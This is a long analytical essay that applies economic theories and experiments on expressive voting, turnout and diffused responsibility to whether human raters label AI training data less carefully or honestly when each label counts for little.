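Tullock's tax costs a voter money only if it passes. Suppose someone values the good outcome at 4, would owe 6 in tax if it passes, and gains 1 in reputation by supporting it whether or not it passes. A person deciding alone refuses, because 4 − 6 + 1 = −1. With a one in ten chance of deciding, the same person agrees, because the expected loss falls to a tenth while the gain in reputation stays the same, and 0.1 × (4 − 6) + 1 = 0.8.

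Effort is different because people use it up whether or not it affects the result. Someone who values the good outcome at 8 would put in 6 units of effort when acting alone, since 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. With a one in ten chance of making the difference, the total falls to 0.1 × 8 − 6 + 1 = −4.2, so the same person wouldn't make the effort.

Reading the responses takes the same time however little the label counts, so theories of voting predict that raters will take less care when each label is one among thousands. Once a rater has read the responses, clicking A takes no more effort than clicking B, and the wrong choice does harm only through its effect on the model. As that effect shrinks, the choice should depend more on what the rater wants to express and less on what it does to the model. Both predictions could be right about the same person on the same item.

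The gain in reputation also depends on who sees each person's choices. Falk and Tirole find that people may behave worse when outsiders see only what the group produced, because outsiders can't tell what each member did. Users see only the finished chatbot, so they can't tell how careful any one rater was. A reviewer who sees each label gives raters a reason to keep up their effort, but also a reason to give the answer the reviewer wants.

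### When a tiny chance is worth a lot

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* that a vote can be worth casting even when it is very unlikely to decide the election, because the result affects the whole population and voters may care about other people. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500 to the population. A voter who values a dollar for a stranger at one cent would value that chance at $5, which might be enough to justify a trip to the polling station. If the electorate and the population both double, the chance of deciding the election roughly halves while the total benefit doubles, so the value to the voter stays at about $5.

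These voters want to affect the result, so they have a reason to study the candidates. They also have a reason to vote for whatever is best for everyone, so they are easy to mistake for expressive voters. Tyran and Wagner point out that someone who truly wants money to go to the poor will vote for a donation whatever the chance that their vote decides the result. An ethical choice is therefore a sign of expressive voting only if it changes with that chance.

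The same calculation works for a label. In the earlier example of tenancy questions, switching one of 10,000 labels changed the predicted preference for short answers by 0.01 percentage points. Suppose a chatbot gives short answers exactly as often as the reward model predicts, and nine million people, or 1% of ChatGPT's users, ask such a question in a year. One label then changes about 900 answers. If each change is an improvement worth 10 cents to the user, the total benefit is $90, which a rater who values a stranger's dollar at one cent would value at 90 cents. At the median wage of $15 an hour in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 90 cents would justify about three and a half minutes of careful reading.

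If the developer then collects a million labels of the same kind, the number of users stays the same, so one label now changes nine answers. The rater values that at just under a cent, or about two seconds' work. Elections avoid this drop in value because the number of people who benefit grows with the number of voters.

Caring about users gives raters a motive to label carefully, but dilution can still weaken that motive. The exception is when a project grows because the chatbot is becoming more popular, since the increase in users could offset each label's smaller influence. Raters who know neither the size of the dataset nor the number of users can't make this calculation, so they will rely on a vague impression of whether the work matters.

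### Care when answering is compulsory

A voter who sees no point in an election can stay at home, but a paid rater has to answer to get paid and so chooses how carefully to answer. Care here runs from 0, for clicking without reading, to 1, for checking everything. More care can bring three benefits. The influence benefit is the value the rater places on improving the model. Warm glow is the satisfaction of having contributed, which does not grow with the good done. The third benefit is the reward from checks, such as a bonus for accuracy or a smaller risk of losing the job.

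Suppose each benefit is proportional to care, while the total cost of effort is half the cost parameter times care squared, because attention gets harder to sustain. The rater does best by choosing

care = (influence benefit + warm glow + reward from checks) / cost

The numbers below are invented. They are for the rater from the first section who supplies 500 labels, first out of 10,000 and then out of a million. The influence benefit is assumed to fall in proportion to the rater's share of the labels, while the cost stays at 8.

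| Situation | Influence benefit | Warm glow | Checks | Care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the labels | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.05% of the labels | 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 0.5025 |
| No influence at all | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.05%, and warm glow halves | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 0.05%, and warm glow disappears | 0.02 | 0 | 3 | 0.38 |

With warm glow fixed, the first hundredfold dilution lowers care by a third. All further dilution lowers it by only another 0.0025, however large the dataset gets. If this is roughly right, dilution could matter when a small team of specialists becomes a large workforce, but hardly at all when a project grows from a million labels to ten million. Other changes would matter more at that stage. If a tighter time limit raised the effort required for careful reading from 8 to 12, care would fall from about 0.50 to 0.34. Removing the checks would cut it to 0.13.

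The last two rows show what happens if sharing responsibility also weakens warm glow. Warm glow doesn't depend on the good done, but a person may take less pride in work that feels less like their own. If so, dilution can reduce care even among raters whose influence was already negligible. It is hard to predict whether pride would shrink gradually as the workforce grows or mostly disappear as soon as a rater learns that one other person is labelling the same item. In the second case, adding many more labels would make little further difference.

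The formula also assumes that the motives can simply be added together, but Bénabou and colleagues allow for cases in which rewards crowd out the wish to do good. In such cases, stricter checks might reduce warm glow while raising the reward for care.

A similar comparison applies to honesty. Suppose a rater concludes that B is better but expects a reviewer to prefer A, and agreeing with the reviewer is worth 0.5. An influence benefit of 2 is enough for the rater to report B, but if the benefit is 0.02, the rater will report B only if their own dislike of misreporting is worth more than 0.48. Dilution would therefore make misreporting more tempting even if the rater read just as carefully. The rater would not face this temptation if the reviewer rewarded accuracy and could recognise it.

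### Telling the theories apart

Mistakes can be mistaken for expressive voting. When a vote is less likely to decide the outcome, people who care only about the outcome have less reason to avoid errors, and some of their errors will happen to favour the noble-looking option. Tyran and Wagner describe a voting experiment in which Shayo and Harel measured error by adding a third option and recording how often people chose it. This option gave the person deciding no extra money and left others worse off, so neither self-interest nor ethics would lead anyone to choose it.

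A developer could do the same by adding a third response that is plainly worse than the other two. If raters choose it more often when they believe their labels count for less, they are taking less care. If they choose it no more often but shift from accurate responses to indignant ones, expression is the more likely explanation. Making the bad response the longest of the three would help catch raters who rely on length.

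The table assumes that pay, checks and the task stay the same, and that raters know about the dilution.

| Theory | Care | Content | Honesty | Observation that would single it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational ignorance | Falls, then levels off once influence is negligible | More guesses and shortcuts | Falls if reviewers favour another answer | Errors rise when a rater's share falls from large to small, but not when it falls further |
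| Low-cost expressive voting | Little change | Moves towards answers that feel good to give | Falls when the satisfying answer is not the one judged better | Choices shift in one direction among raters who still read closely |
| Moral bias | Little change | Moves towards answers that raters consider morally better | Can rise if self-interest favoured misreporting | The shift appears mainly where ethics and self-interest conflict |
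| Diffusion of responsibility | Falls, perhaps as soon as one other person shares the item | More guesses and shortcuts | Falls if the excuse also covers misreporting | Care falls when others share an item, even if the label's weight stays the same |
| Concern for users (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan) | Falls if the number of users is fixed, holds if it grows with the dataset | Favours users, with more errors if care falls | Holds while influence still seems worth something | Care rises when raters learn that more people use the model |
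| Fixed warm glow and checks, with no influence motive | No change | No change | No change | Work stays the same when raters learn their share |

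## What people do in elections when one vote counts for less

Economists have tested these theories on voters, mostly students who vote in small groups on how to use real money. Experiments on which option people choose are relevant to expressive labelling. Experiments on turnout are relevant to effort, because voting, like reading, takes the same time whether or not it changes anything. One experiment also let people decide whether to find out what they were voting on. Raters are in a similar position, since they have to answer but can skip the reading.

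### Which option people choose

Experimenters can set the exact chance that a vote decides the outcome by replacing the vote count with a lottery. They draw one voter at random and carry out that person's choice for the whole group, so with 11 voters, each has a 9% chance of deciding. Feddersen and colleagues used this method to test their own moral-bias argument on 104 people, with each voter's chance of deciding set between 9% and 100%. According to Tyran and Wagner's survey of this research, one option paid the voters more, while the other was fairer and produced more money overall. People could also abstain, which saved them a fee.

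The fair option did better when each vote counted for less, as the argument predicts. But votes for the selfish option fell more than votes for the fair one rose, so much of the shift came from selfish voters abstaining. Raters can't abstain, so only the rise in votes for the fair option could have a parallel in their work. Even with selfish voters dropping out, fewer than half of those who voted chose the fair option.

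Shayo and Harel tested much smaller chances on 360 people. Each group of six voted on how to divide $50. Four were regular voters, whose pay depended on the result, and two were observers with no money at stake. The lottery favoured some people over others, so a regular voter's chance of deciding the result ranged from 24% down to 0.01%. Regular voters' support for equal shares was 29% when that chance was 24% and 40% when it was 0.01%. The low-cost theory predicts a rise, but this one is modest for a 2,400-fold fall in the chance of deciding. It was also significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone could produce a gap this large nearly one time in ten.

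The third option, which nobody had a reason to choose, makes the result more convincing than the significance level suggests. With only two options, carelessness could explain the whole rise in support for equal shares from 29% to 40%. Random clicks would split evenly, so the rise would occur if about half of the voters with a 0.01% chance stopped paying attention. With three options, random clicks give each option a third, so random clicking alone could not raise support from 29% to 40%. The check would still miss people who looked just long enough to rule out the bad option and then guessed between the other two.

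Like the observers, and unlike the regular voters, most raters have no money at stake. Between 75% and 100% of observers chose equal shares at each level of pivotality, with no sign that a smaller chance of deciding the outcome changed their choices. This suggests that dilution alone won't change the answers of a rater with nothing at stake. But the observers probably wanted equal shares to win and also wanted to vote for them. A rater who enjoys siding with the tenant but knows that the indignant answer is wrong has a conflict that the observers didn't have.

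In an experiment with 459 people, Kamenica and Egan Brad found no effect from changing the chance that a person's vote would decide the outcome. They put people in groups of nine, gave each person $5, $10 or $15, and asked whether to share the money equally or let everyone keep what they had. Some groups decided by majority vote. In others, one member decided alone and the rest said what they would have done, knowing that their answers would change nothing. If the low-cost theory were right, money should have influenced the people who decided alone the most and those without a say the least.

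Money influenced all three groups about equally. Its effect on people who decided alone was at most 2.7 percentage points larger than on majority voters, and at most 3.2 points larger than on the powerless (95% confidence). Some powerless members may have answered as if their choice counted, because the question asked them to imagine deciding, but the conclusion is the same without them. People's political views partly predicted how they voted, but no more strongly when their votes counted for less. These results are harder to reconcile with the low-cost theory than a null result from a small study would be.

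Tyran found a different pattern among 220 people who voted in classrooms on whether to donate about $10 each to charity. He varied the share of yes votes needed to pass the proposal, from 1% to 99%, and asked people how they expected others to vote. In one version, everyone had to donate if the proposal passed, while in the other, only those who had voted yes had to. People voted yes more often when they expected others to vote yes, which political scientists call bandwagon voting. The low-cost theory predicts instead that people will vote yes more often when they are sure that their own vote will cost them nothing.

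People who like a proposal may assume that others like it too, so an apparent bandwagon effect could be wishful thinking. Bischoff and Egbert partly addressed this problem by varying what they told people about how earlier groups had voted. Their 418 voters favoured charities that were popular with others and charities they thought important. They also voted for donations more often when they thought their own vote was less likely to decide the outcome. All three motives may therefore operate at once, though the study didn't measure which was strongest.

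Bandwagon labelling would be another shared habit that could distort a reward model, whether or not dilution had anything to do with it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Tyran and Wagner count two studies that clearly support the low-cost theory (Feddersen and colleagues, and Bischoff and Egbert), three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. Even "weakly" overstates the support from some studies. Höchtl and colleagues found that people who thought their vote would decide the result were less willing to vote for sharing money with poorer members, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fischer found a significant effect in a class of 82 students only after leaving out the 62 who voted the same way under every rule. The count also gives Fischer's 82 students as much weight as Kamenica and Egan Brad's 459 participants.

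Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the experiments were designed. Experimenters who use real majority votes usually add voters to make each vote less likely to decide the result, but a larger group also collects more for the charity and imposes the result on more people. They also can't set the chance of a tie directly, so they often have to ask people what they expect. The lottery avoids both problems, but it makes people think about probabilities, which ordinary voters rarely do. It also makes the winner fully responsible for the result, so they can't tell themselves that the group decided, as people can in an ordinary vote.

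That matters for raters because the excuse "someone else will catch it" depends on shared responsibility. The lottery experiments test whether people respond to a smaller chance of having an effect, but provide little evidence on whether people relax in a crowd. Neither design reproduces the tiny but almost certain effect of a label on a reward model.

People also differ in why they vote. Tyran and Wagner cite Swedish surveys in which most people gave more than one reason, including self-interest, social norms and the wish to express an opinion. The average could therefore show no change even if a minority were expressive voters, or if two groups moved in opposite directions.

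Requiring more votes to pass a proposal can make each vote less likely to decide the result, even if the committee stays the same size. If the other four members of a five-person committee are each equally likely to vote yes or no, one member's vote decides the result 37.5% of the time under majority rule, 25% of the time if four yes votes are needed and about 6% of the time if all five are. *Counting on my vote not counting* (Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, 2022) models a committee whose members enjoy voting for a proposal they consider ethical, but must all pay if it passes. Under certain conditions, the model predicts that members will vote yes more often when the committee is larger or the proposal needs more votes to pass. The model also lets members differ in how far they think through what others will do. Someone who votes yes because they expect the others to block the proposal may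 have to pay if the others vote yes for the same reason.

Later evidence from larger groups favours the theory, at least when the selfish choice is worth little. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, Momsen and Ohndorf (2022) had students in Innsbruck vote in groups of 3 or 11. The students could not abstain. In each of 24 rounds, they chose between two options that differed in how much they paid group members and how much they contributed to carbon offsets, which fund cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. One vote decided the result in about 38% of cases in the small groups and 12.5% in the large ones.

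When the option that did less for the climate paid at most one euro more, it received 57% of votes in the small groups and about 41% in the large groups. When it paid €1.50 or €2 more, the large groups chose the greener option no more often than the small ones. This fits a trade-off in which voters express their ideals when doing so is cheap enough.

Voting green more often in larger groups also fits voters who care about the climate. Every member's contribution depended on the result, so a deciding vote in a group of 11 bought almost four times as much offsetting as one in a group of 3. That roughly makes up for the smaller chance of deciding, since 12.5% of 11 contributions is about 1.4 and 38% of 3 is about 1.1. The expected cost to the voter's own pocket fell by two thirds. A voter who wanted only to reduce emissions at a reasonable price would therefore have voted green more often in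 the larger group, as Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's argument implies. But a deciding green vote also took money from the other members, which would have held some of these people back.

### When some members have more votes than others

In all of these comparisons, the effect of having a smaller say may be mixed up with the effect of being in a larger group. Weighted voting avoids this by keeping the group the same size and giving some members more votes than others. Maaser and Stratmann (2021) used it in *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees* to study dishonesty among 120 students in Virginia, most of whom served on committees of five.

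Each committee advised an outsider on which of two projects would pay the outsider more. Only the committee knew the answer. In most rounds, the project that paid the outsider more paid the committee less. If the outsider chose the committee's preferred project, one randomly drawn member received 16 experimental dollars and the outsider received 4. The other project reversed these amounts. Outsiders followed the advice about 80% of the time, so lying usually earned the committee more. Members could not abstain, and they didn't learn how others had voted until the end.

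The same person had one vote in some rounds and two or three in others. In committees where two members had two votes each, a person was 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote for the false advice when they had two votes than when they had one. Where one member had three votes and the rest had one, the difference was 5.9 points. Comparing people with themselves rules out that the members with more votes happened to be less honest.

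The size of the effect doesn't closely match a member's chance of deciding the outcome. If everyone else is equally likely to vote for either message, a member with two votes decides the outcome 50% of the time and a colleague with one vote 25% of the time. In the other kind of committee, the member with three votes decides it 87.5% of the time and a colleague with one vote 12.5%. The gap in influence was three times as large there, but the gap in dishonesty was no larger. The two estimates of the gap in dishonesty are close enough that they might be equal, so perhaps people reacted to having more say than their colleagues, and not to how much more.

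People with less influence were more honest, which is more reassuring about dilution's effect on raters who want to sabotage the model than on those who misreport to please a reviewer. A committee member gained from lying only if the group sent the false message and the outsider believed it. A rater who wants to sabotage the model also gains only through the outcome, but one who misreports to please a reviewer benefits straight away, however little the label affects the model.

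Equal committees, as groups, sent false advice in 85% of rounds where their interests conflicted with the outsider's, compared with 81% for committees with two stronger members and about 76% for those with one. Chance could explain these differences. Maaser and Stratmann suggest that equals may find it easier to share guilt, but their experiment can't establish this because it didn't measure guilt. If they are right, it would matter for labelling because raters on a project usually have equal weight.

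### Whether people bother to vote

In laboratory elections, people seem to skip voting more often when they think their vote won't matter. Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and voting decisions*, ran elections in which voting had a cost, asked people how likely their vote was to decide the result, and rewarded accurate answers. People who thought their vote was more likely to be decisive were more likely to vote. The theory implies a sharper pattern, in which everyone votes above a certain probability and nobody votes below it. Some people learned from experience, but many continued to greatly overestimate their chance of deciding the result. Labbé St-Vincent (2013), in *An experimental test of the pivotal voter model*, reproduced these findings with a different design.

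Raters who don't know how large the dataset is may overestimate their influence too, which would keep them motivated to take care until they learned its size.

Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, found that laboratory voters were more likely to vote the further ahead they expected their side to be. People who cared only about influencing the result would have been less likely to vote, because a single vote is less likely to decide a landslide. Like Tyran's voters, these people may have wanted to be on the winning side.

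Turnout in real elections tends to be higher when the electorate is small or the race is close. This doesn't show that voters calculate their influence, because close races also attract more campaign money, news coverage and pressure from friends. Comparisons between small and large labelling projects have the same problem, because the projects may differ in more than size.

In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) got around this by showing different polls to people voting in the same race. Their first experiment covered more than 16,000 people in 13 US states before the 2010 elections for governor. They randomly showed some participants the closest recent poll and others the most lopsided one, then checked official records to see who voted. The roughly 6,700 people for whom they had data on beliefs greatly overestimated the chance of a very close race. The median participant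 thought there was a 10% chance that fewer than 100 votes would separate the candidates.

A close poll raised the perceived chance of such a result by 2.5 percentage points, but turnout didn't change significantly. In 2014 the researchers sent postcards with poll results to about 80,000 households. Including households that got no postcard, this experiment covered 1.38 million voters. Again, seeing a close poll rather than a lopsided one had no significant effect on turnout, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points.

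The change in beliefs in the first experiment may have felt small to voters. A 10% chance of a margin below 100 votes, spread evenly over the roughly 200 possible margins, gives one vote about a 1 in 2,000 chance of deciding the election. Raising that 10% by 2.5 percentage points increases the chance to 1 in 1,600. For someone who would gain $10,000 if the better candidate won, the value of voting would rise from about $5 to $6.25. A voter who did this calculation might respond a little, but the change is much smaller than in a laboratory, where experimenters can shift a vote's chance of mattering by tens of percentage points.

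In the published version, from 2020, Gerber and colleagues are also more cautious, warning that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls changed people's beliefs. Enos and Fowler got a similar result in a smaller experiment. They phoned voters in a Massachusetts district to say that its last election had ended in a tie and the next would probably be close. They found no overall effect on turnout among the 936 people they reached.

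One large field experiment, reported in Biggers, Hendry and Huber's *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (2024), did find an effect. They argue that a poll about a particular race may change what people believe about the candidates as well as about their own influence. So they phoned voters in seven states and described a whole class of contests as having been decided by a small or a large margin. Turnout was higher among voters who heard the small-margin message than among those who heard the large-margin message or an ordinary reminder to vote.

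These results may not conflict. Gerber and colleagues' interval includes a small effect, and hearing that elections of a certain kind come down to a few votes may be more vivid than seeing a poll at 51 to 49. That message may also work for reasons other than the chance that one vote decides the result, for example by making people feel that others are counting on them.

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, also found that close polls affected Swiss referendums. The polls helped the side that was behind, and the estimated effects were large enough to reverse some important results under plausible conditions. Gerber and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the study, point out that it relied on differences in regional newspaper coverage. Whole communities saw the polls, so campaigners and neighbours could have reacted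 to them, not only individual voters.

The turnout evidence fits the idea that losing influence noticeably lowers turnout when people have a substantial amount, but has an effect that is hard to detect once their influence is tiny. The laboratory results are more relevant to a rater whose share of the labels falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the real elections to a dataset that grows from a million labels to ten million. But many of the reasons people vote don't seem to depend on influence at all. Tyran and Wagner describe French overseas territories where some people voted after exit polls from the mainland had already shown who had won. Knowing the result lowered turnout by only about 11%.

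Teaching people why a single vote hardly seems worth casting can still lower turnout. In an experiment by Blais and Young, it lowered students' turnout by seven percentage points. Blais and Young thought the lesson had weakened the students' sense of duty, not changed their estimate of the odds that one vote would matter. A developer who tells raters how little each label counts might likewise damage the pride that kept them careful, even if influence was never their reason for taking care.

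### Whether people look before they vote

In the second half of Momsen and Ohndorf's experiment, voters still saw what each option paid, but one option's contribution to carbon offsets stayed hidden unless they clicked a button. The click nominally cost about one euro cent, but rounding made it effectively free. Voters had to vote whether or not they looked.

In the experiment, people also decided alone, as if buying a product, and in groups of three where a lottery picked one member's choice. The table shows the share of choices that went to the less green option when it paid at most one euro more.

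| Who decides | Contribution shown | Contribution hidden until clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, alone | 37.7% | 61.6% |
| Group of 3, by lottery | 48.6% | 63.3% |
| Group of 3, by majority | 56.6% | 65.9% |
| Group of 11, by majority | 40.5% | 64.5% |

When voters could see the contribution, groups of 11 voted green much more often than groups of 3. When they had to click to see it, the difference almost disappeared. Hiding the information raised selfish voting by 24 percentage points in the large groups and by 9 in the small ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. In the first round, before anyone knew that more would follow, selfish voting in the large groups was 9% with the contribution visible and 45% with it hidden, though few people faced a conflict in that round.

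Momsen and Ohndorf conclude that voters used ignorance as an excuse. Someone who doesn't know that the better-paid option is worse for the climate can take the money without feeling like a hypocrite. In a large group, voting green is also an inexpensive way to feel good about oneself, but voters who avoid finding out which option is worse for the climate can feel just as good and keep the money too.

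In the large groups, at least seven in ten votes must have come from people who had passed up free information about the consequences. Across all the rounds where pay and climate conflicted, 75.9% of votes in these groups were selfish, but among voters who had clicked the button to see the information, the figure was only 18.2%. Even if everyone who didn't click voted selfishly, at most 29% of the votes could have come from people who did.

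This doesn't establish that larger groups looked less often. The same arithmetic gives 47% for the groups of three that decided by majority, but that is also an upper limit. Selfish voting was already common in the small groups when everyone could see the contribution, so hiding the contribution had less room to increase it. People who decided alone reacted almost exactly as strongly as voters in groups of 11, so people can avoid looking even when their choice decides the outcome.

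Simple inattention doesn't explain everything either. Some people who hadn't looked chose the option that paid them less, which suggests they weren't paying much attention. But up to 43% of those who did look made the selfish choice, depending on how the group decided. People who meant to take the money anyway would have had no reason to click if clicking had felt like work.

Mechtenberg and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a field experiment that Momsen and Ohndorf discuss. There, people's wish to see themselves as moral biased how they interpreted information and how they voted, but not which information they gathered. If the same holds for labelling, raters who read everything could still interpret it in a way that favours a convenient answer.

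The Innsbruck voters avoided information they could have got in a moment, whereas a rater may need ten minutes to check a legal claim or a piece of code. That gives raters a much stronger reason to skip the work, even without a guilty conscience. But unlike the Innsbruck voters, many raters have individual answers reviewed.

The two situations also differ in what people can see without effort. Voters had to click to learn which option was the noble one, so those who didn't click had no clear way to vote for their ideals. In the tenancy example, a rater can see response A's indignant tone at a glance, but finding its mistake about the law takes some checking. The rater can therefore side with the tenant in four seconds without reading carefully.

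## What people do when their choices train an algorithm

An election result takes effect once, but an algorithm that learns from a label goes on to make choices in cases the rater never sees. Two research teams have run experiments in which people's choices trained an algorithm, or people believed they did. Only one team told people how much of the training data they supplied, and its main experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing dilution in AI training.

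### One trainer, two trainers or a hundred

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, recruited students in Frankfurt for an online experiment and put them in pairs. Both members of each pair first completed five tedious number searches, so that each helped earn the money they would share. The experimenters then randomly picked one member, the decider, to make 30 choices between two ways of splitting money with the other, the receiver. Economists call this a dictator game because the receiver has no say.

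The selfish option always paid the decider at least as much as the generous one. In an invented example, the selfish option gives the decider €8 and the receiver €2, while the generous option gives each €6. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 30 rounds at random and paid both people accordingly.

In a 31st round, an algorithm chose in the decider's place. It used earlier choices to predict which option the decider would have picked, and the experimenters paid out that option too. This round made up half of each person's total payoff, and deciders knew about it before their first choice.

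The algorithm was a random forest, a standard method that builds many decision trees and uses the prediction most of them make. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the amounts on offer, such as whether the decider would end up behind the receiver. Klockmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on six of each decider's choices that they had held back from training, and it predicted 84% of them correctly. Always guessing the selfish option would have scored about 74%, so the algorithm had learned something about individual deciders or situations, but not much.

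Each person took part in one of four versions of the experiment. The instructions gave the exact weight of the decider's data, and participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. The last column covers the rounds in which one option was better for the decider and the other was better for the receiver.

| Version | Decider's share of the training data | Whose money the algorithm divided | Deciders | Selfish choices |
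| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole trainer | 100% | The decider's own pair | 34 | 66.0% |
| One of 100 trainers | 1% | The decider's own pair | 29 | 80.3% |
| One of two trainers | 50% | The decider's own pair, with an extra payment to the other trainer's pair | 34 | 80.1% |
| Sole trainer for another pair | 100% | Another pair | 30 | 68.5% |

Deciders who supplied 1% of the data were selfish 14 percentage points more often than those who supplied all of it. Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight the average decider gave to the receiver's money when the decider was ahead. A weight of 0 means caring only about one's own money, and 0.5 means caring equally about both. The weight was 0.39 for deciders who supplied all the data and 0.25 for those who shared the training, whether with one other person or with 99.

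A decider with a weight of 0.39 will give up €1 if the receiver gains more than about €1.50, while one with a weight of 0.25 will do so only if the receiver gains more than about €3. In the invented example, the generous option costs the decider €2 and gives the receiver €4 more, so the first decider would choose it and the second would not.

Sharing the training with others reduced a decider's influence only in the 31st round. In each of the other 30, the decider alone determined what the receiver would get if the experimenters drew that round. Yet people who knew that their choices made up 1% of an algorithm's data were less generous in those rounds. If sharing the training gave them an excuse, they used it in rounds where it didn't apply.

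### Responsibility or money

A sole trainer who chose selfishly trained the algorithm to choose selfishly for them in the 31st round. A trainer who was one of 100 had almost no influence over their payment in that round, and might have taken more money in the first 30 rounds to make up for it. Money, rather than responsibility, could then explain the difference between 66.0% and 80.3%.

The fourth version separates influence over one's own payment from responsibility for someone else's. Deciders supplied all the data for an algorithm that divided another pair's money, while a stranger's choices trained the algorithm that divided their own in the 31st round. If losing influence over their own money made people selfish, this group should have resembled the one-in-100 group, at about 80%. Its figure was 68.5%, close to that of the sole trainers, and chance could easily explain the small difference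 between those two groups. The 12-point gap between the fourth group and the one-in-100 group is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, going by the reported standard errors.

The fourth group also makes the main result more believable. Both comparisons that Klockmann and colleagues emphasise use the same 34 sole trainers, so if those 34 happened to be unusually generous, both results would be inflated. But the fourth group had 30 other people who were also solely responsible, and they behaved much the same. Comparing all 64 sole trainers with the 63 people who shared the training gives a gap of 13 points, more than three times its standard error. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it should be given somewhat less weight, but it is still stronger evidence than either of the separate comparisons.

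Klockmann and colleagues infer from people's choices that those who shared the training felt less responsible. But a selfish choice also takes less attention than a generous one, because the decider only has to see which of two numbers is larger, whereas weighing up the receiver's interests means looking at all four. People could therefore have taken the larger number as a shortcut, in which case the experiment unintentionally measured something close to careless labelling. Random clicking can't explain the result, because it would have pulled selfish choices down towards 50%. Decision times for each round would help to show whether people felt less responsible or took the shortcut.

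### A step or a steady decline

Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. This suggests that people respond to whether they share responsibility, but not much to how many others they share it with.

Selfishness might instead rise in proportion to the share of the data that other people supply. The one-in-two group would then fall about halfway between the sole trainers and the one-in-100 group, at 73%. It was at 80%, and given the standard errors, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. So the data fit a step better than a straight line, but don't rule out the line. They also don't show that the two groups who shared the training were equally selfish, since the true difference could be as large as nine points in either direction.

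A third possibility is that each doubling of the number of trainers has the same effect. There are almost seven doublings between 1 and 100, so the first would account for only about two of the 14 points. That would put the one-in-two group at 68%, which fits the data worst of all.

These patterns differ in what they predict for the rater in the first section whose share of the labels falls from 5% to 0.05%. If selfishness rises in a single step, the full effect came when the first colleague joined the project. If it rises in proportion to other people's share, about 95% of the effect was already present when the rater still supplied 5% of the labels. Only the doubling pattern predicts another large change, of about 14 points, when the rater's share falls a hundredfold. A developer who compares a project with 10,000 labels to one with a million might therefore find no difference in care,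 even if sharing the work had already made the raters on both projects less careful.

This conclusion rests on one group of only 34 people. Klockmann and colleagues had data from 61 deciders in the one-in-two version, but used only those who took part over the same period as the other groups. That keeps the comparison fair but leaves out almost half the data. The step might also be in a different place for raters, who never start out as the only trainer and so have no sole responsibility to lose.

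### Why dilution didn't make people more ethical

The Frankfurt deciders behaved worse when their choices counted for less. We would expect the opposite from the moral-bias argument, because people then give up less by doing the right thing.

Part of the explanation is that dilution removed only some of the expected loss from being generous, whereas in a large election it removes almost all of the expected loss from voting for the fair option. For a sole trainer in Frankfurt, a generous choice lowered the expected payoff in two ways, through the round itself and through the algorithm. Dilution removed only the second loss. The moral-bias effect should therefore have been weaker than in an election, but it should still have made people more generous.

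In the fourth version, the deciders also escaped the second loss, because their choices no longer trained the algorithm that paid them, but they were no more generous than the ordinary sole trainers. Halving the personal cost of generosity seems to have had little effect, while sharing responsibility had a large one.

This also helps explain the contrast with Maaser and Stratmann's committee members, who were more honest when they had fewer votes. They could gain from lying only by influencing the group's advice, whereas a Frankfurt decider who chose selfishly stood to gain from that round whatever the algorithm later did.

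Reading carefully takes a rater just as long when the label is one among thousands. In that respect it is more like generosity in the Frankfurt study than honesty on a committee. The result is therefore stronger support for predicting that raters will put in less effort than for predicting which response they will choose after reading both.

### How far the Frankfurt result goes

The final version appeared in the *European Economic Review* as *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025). Its abstract still reports the main conclusion that spreading responsibility made people's choices more selfish. It also rules out the explanation that people were reacting to the effects of their choices on others outside the pair. The percentages above come from the 2022 working paper.

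According to the abstract, the weaker social preferences also led to algorithms that favour selfish decisions. Pooling people's choices would push an algorithm in that direction even if their behaviour stayed the same. Suppose 66% of people choose the selfish option in a given situation. An algorithm trained on one of them, picked at random, will choose selfishly there about 66% of the time. One trained on all of them will do so nearly every time, because it follows the majority. So if a model became more selfish as the number of trainers grew, a developer couldn't conclude from this that the trainers had become more selfish.

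The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had 127 deciders split into four groups. The p-values for the two main comparisons are 0.019 and 0.010, and the true difference between a sole trainer and one of 100 could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. When Klockmann and colleagues controlled for age, gender, field and length of study, the differences remained significant only at the 10% level. But they registered their hypotheses and sample size before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

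The experiment is hard to apply to raters partly because the deciders were mostly economics students in their mid-twenties who earned about €14 for 45 minutes, but mainly because of what it measured. The choices had no correct answer, and each selfish choice paid the decider more, while most raters earn the same whether they click A or B. A rater's nearest equivalent is skimming, which saves time at the users' expense. The experiment may therefore be a reasonable guide to a rater who is paid per label and can finish sooner by not reading. It is a much weaker guide to someone on an hourly wage with no time limit.

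The receiver was also a real person who had done the same tedious work and would lose money that day, whereas a rater's carelessness does slight harm to strangers much later. If people will use a flimsy excuse to harm a partner in the same experiment, they might use it more readily when the harm falls on people they will never meet. But Klockmann and colleagues told deciders exactly how much weight their choices carried, and raters seldom know this. That matters less if care drops in a single step once others share the influence, because almost every rater knows that there are other raters.

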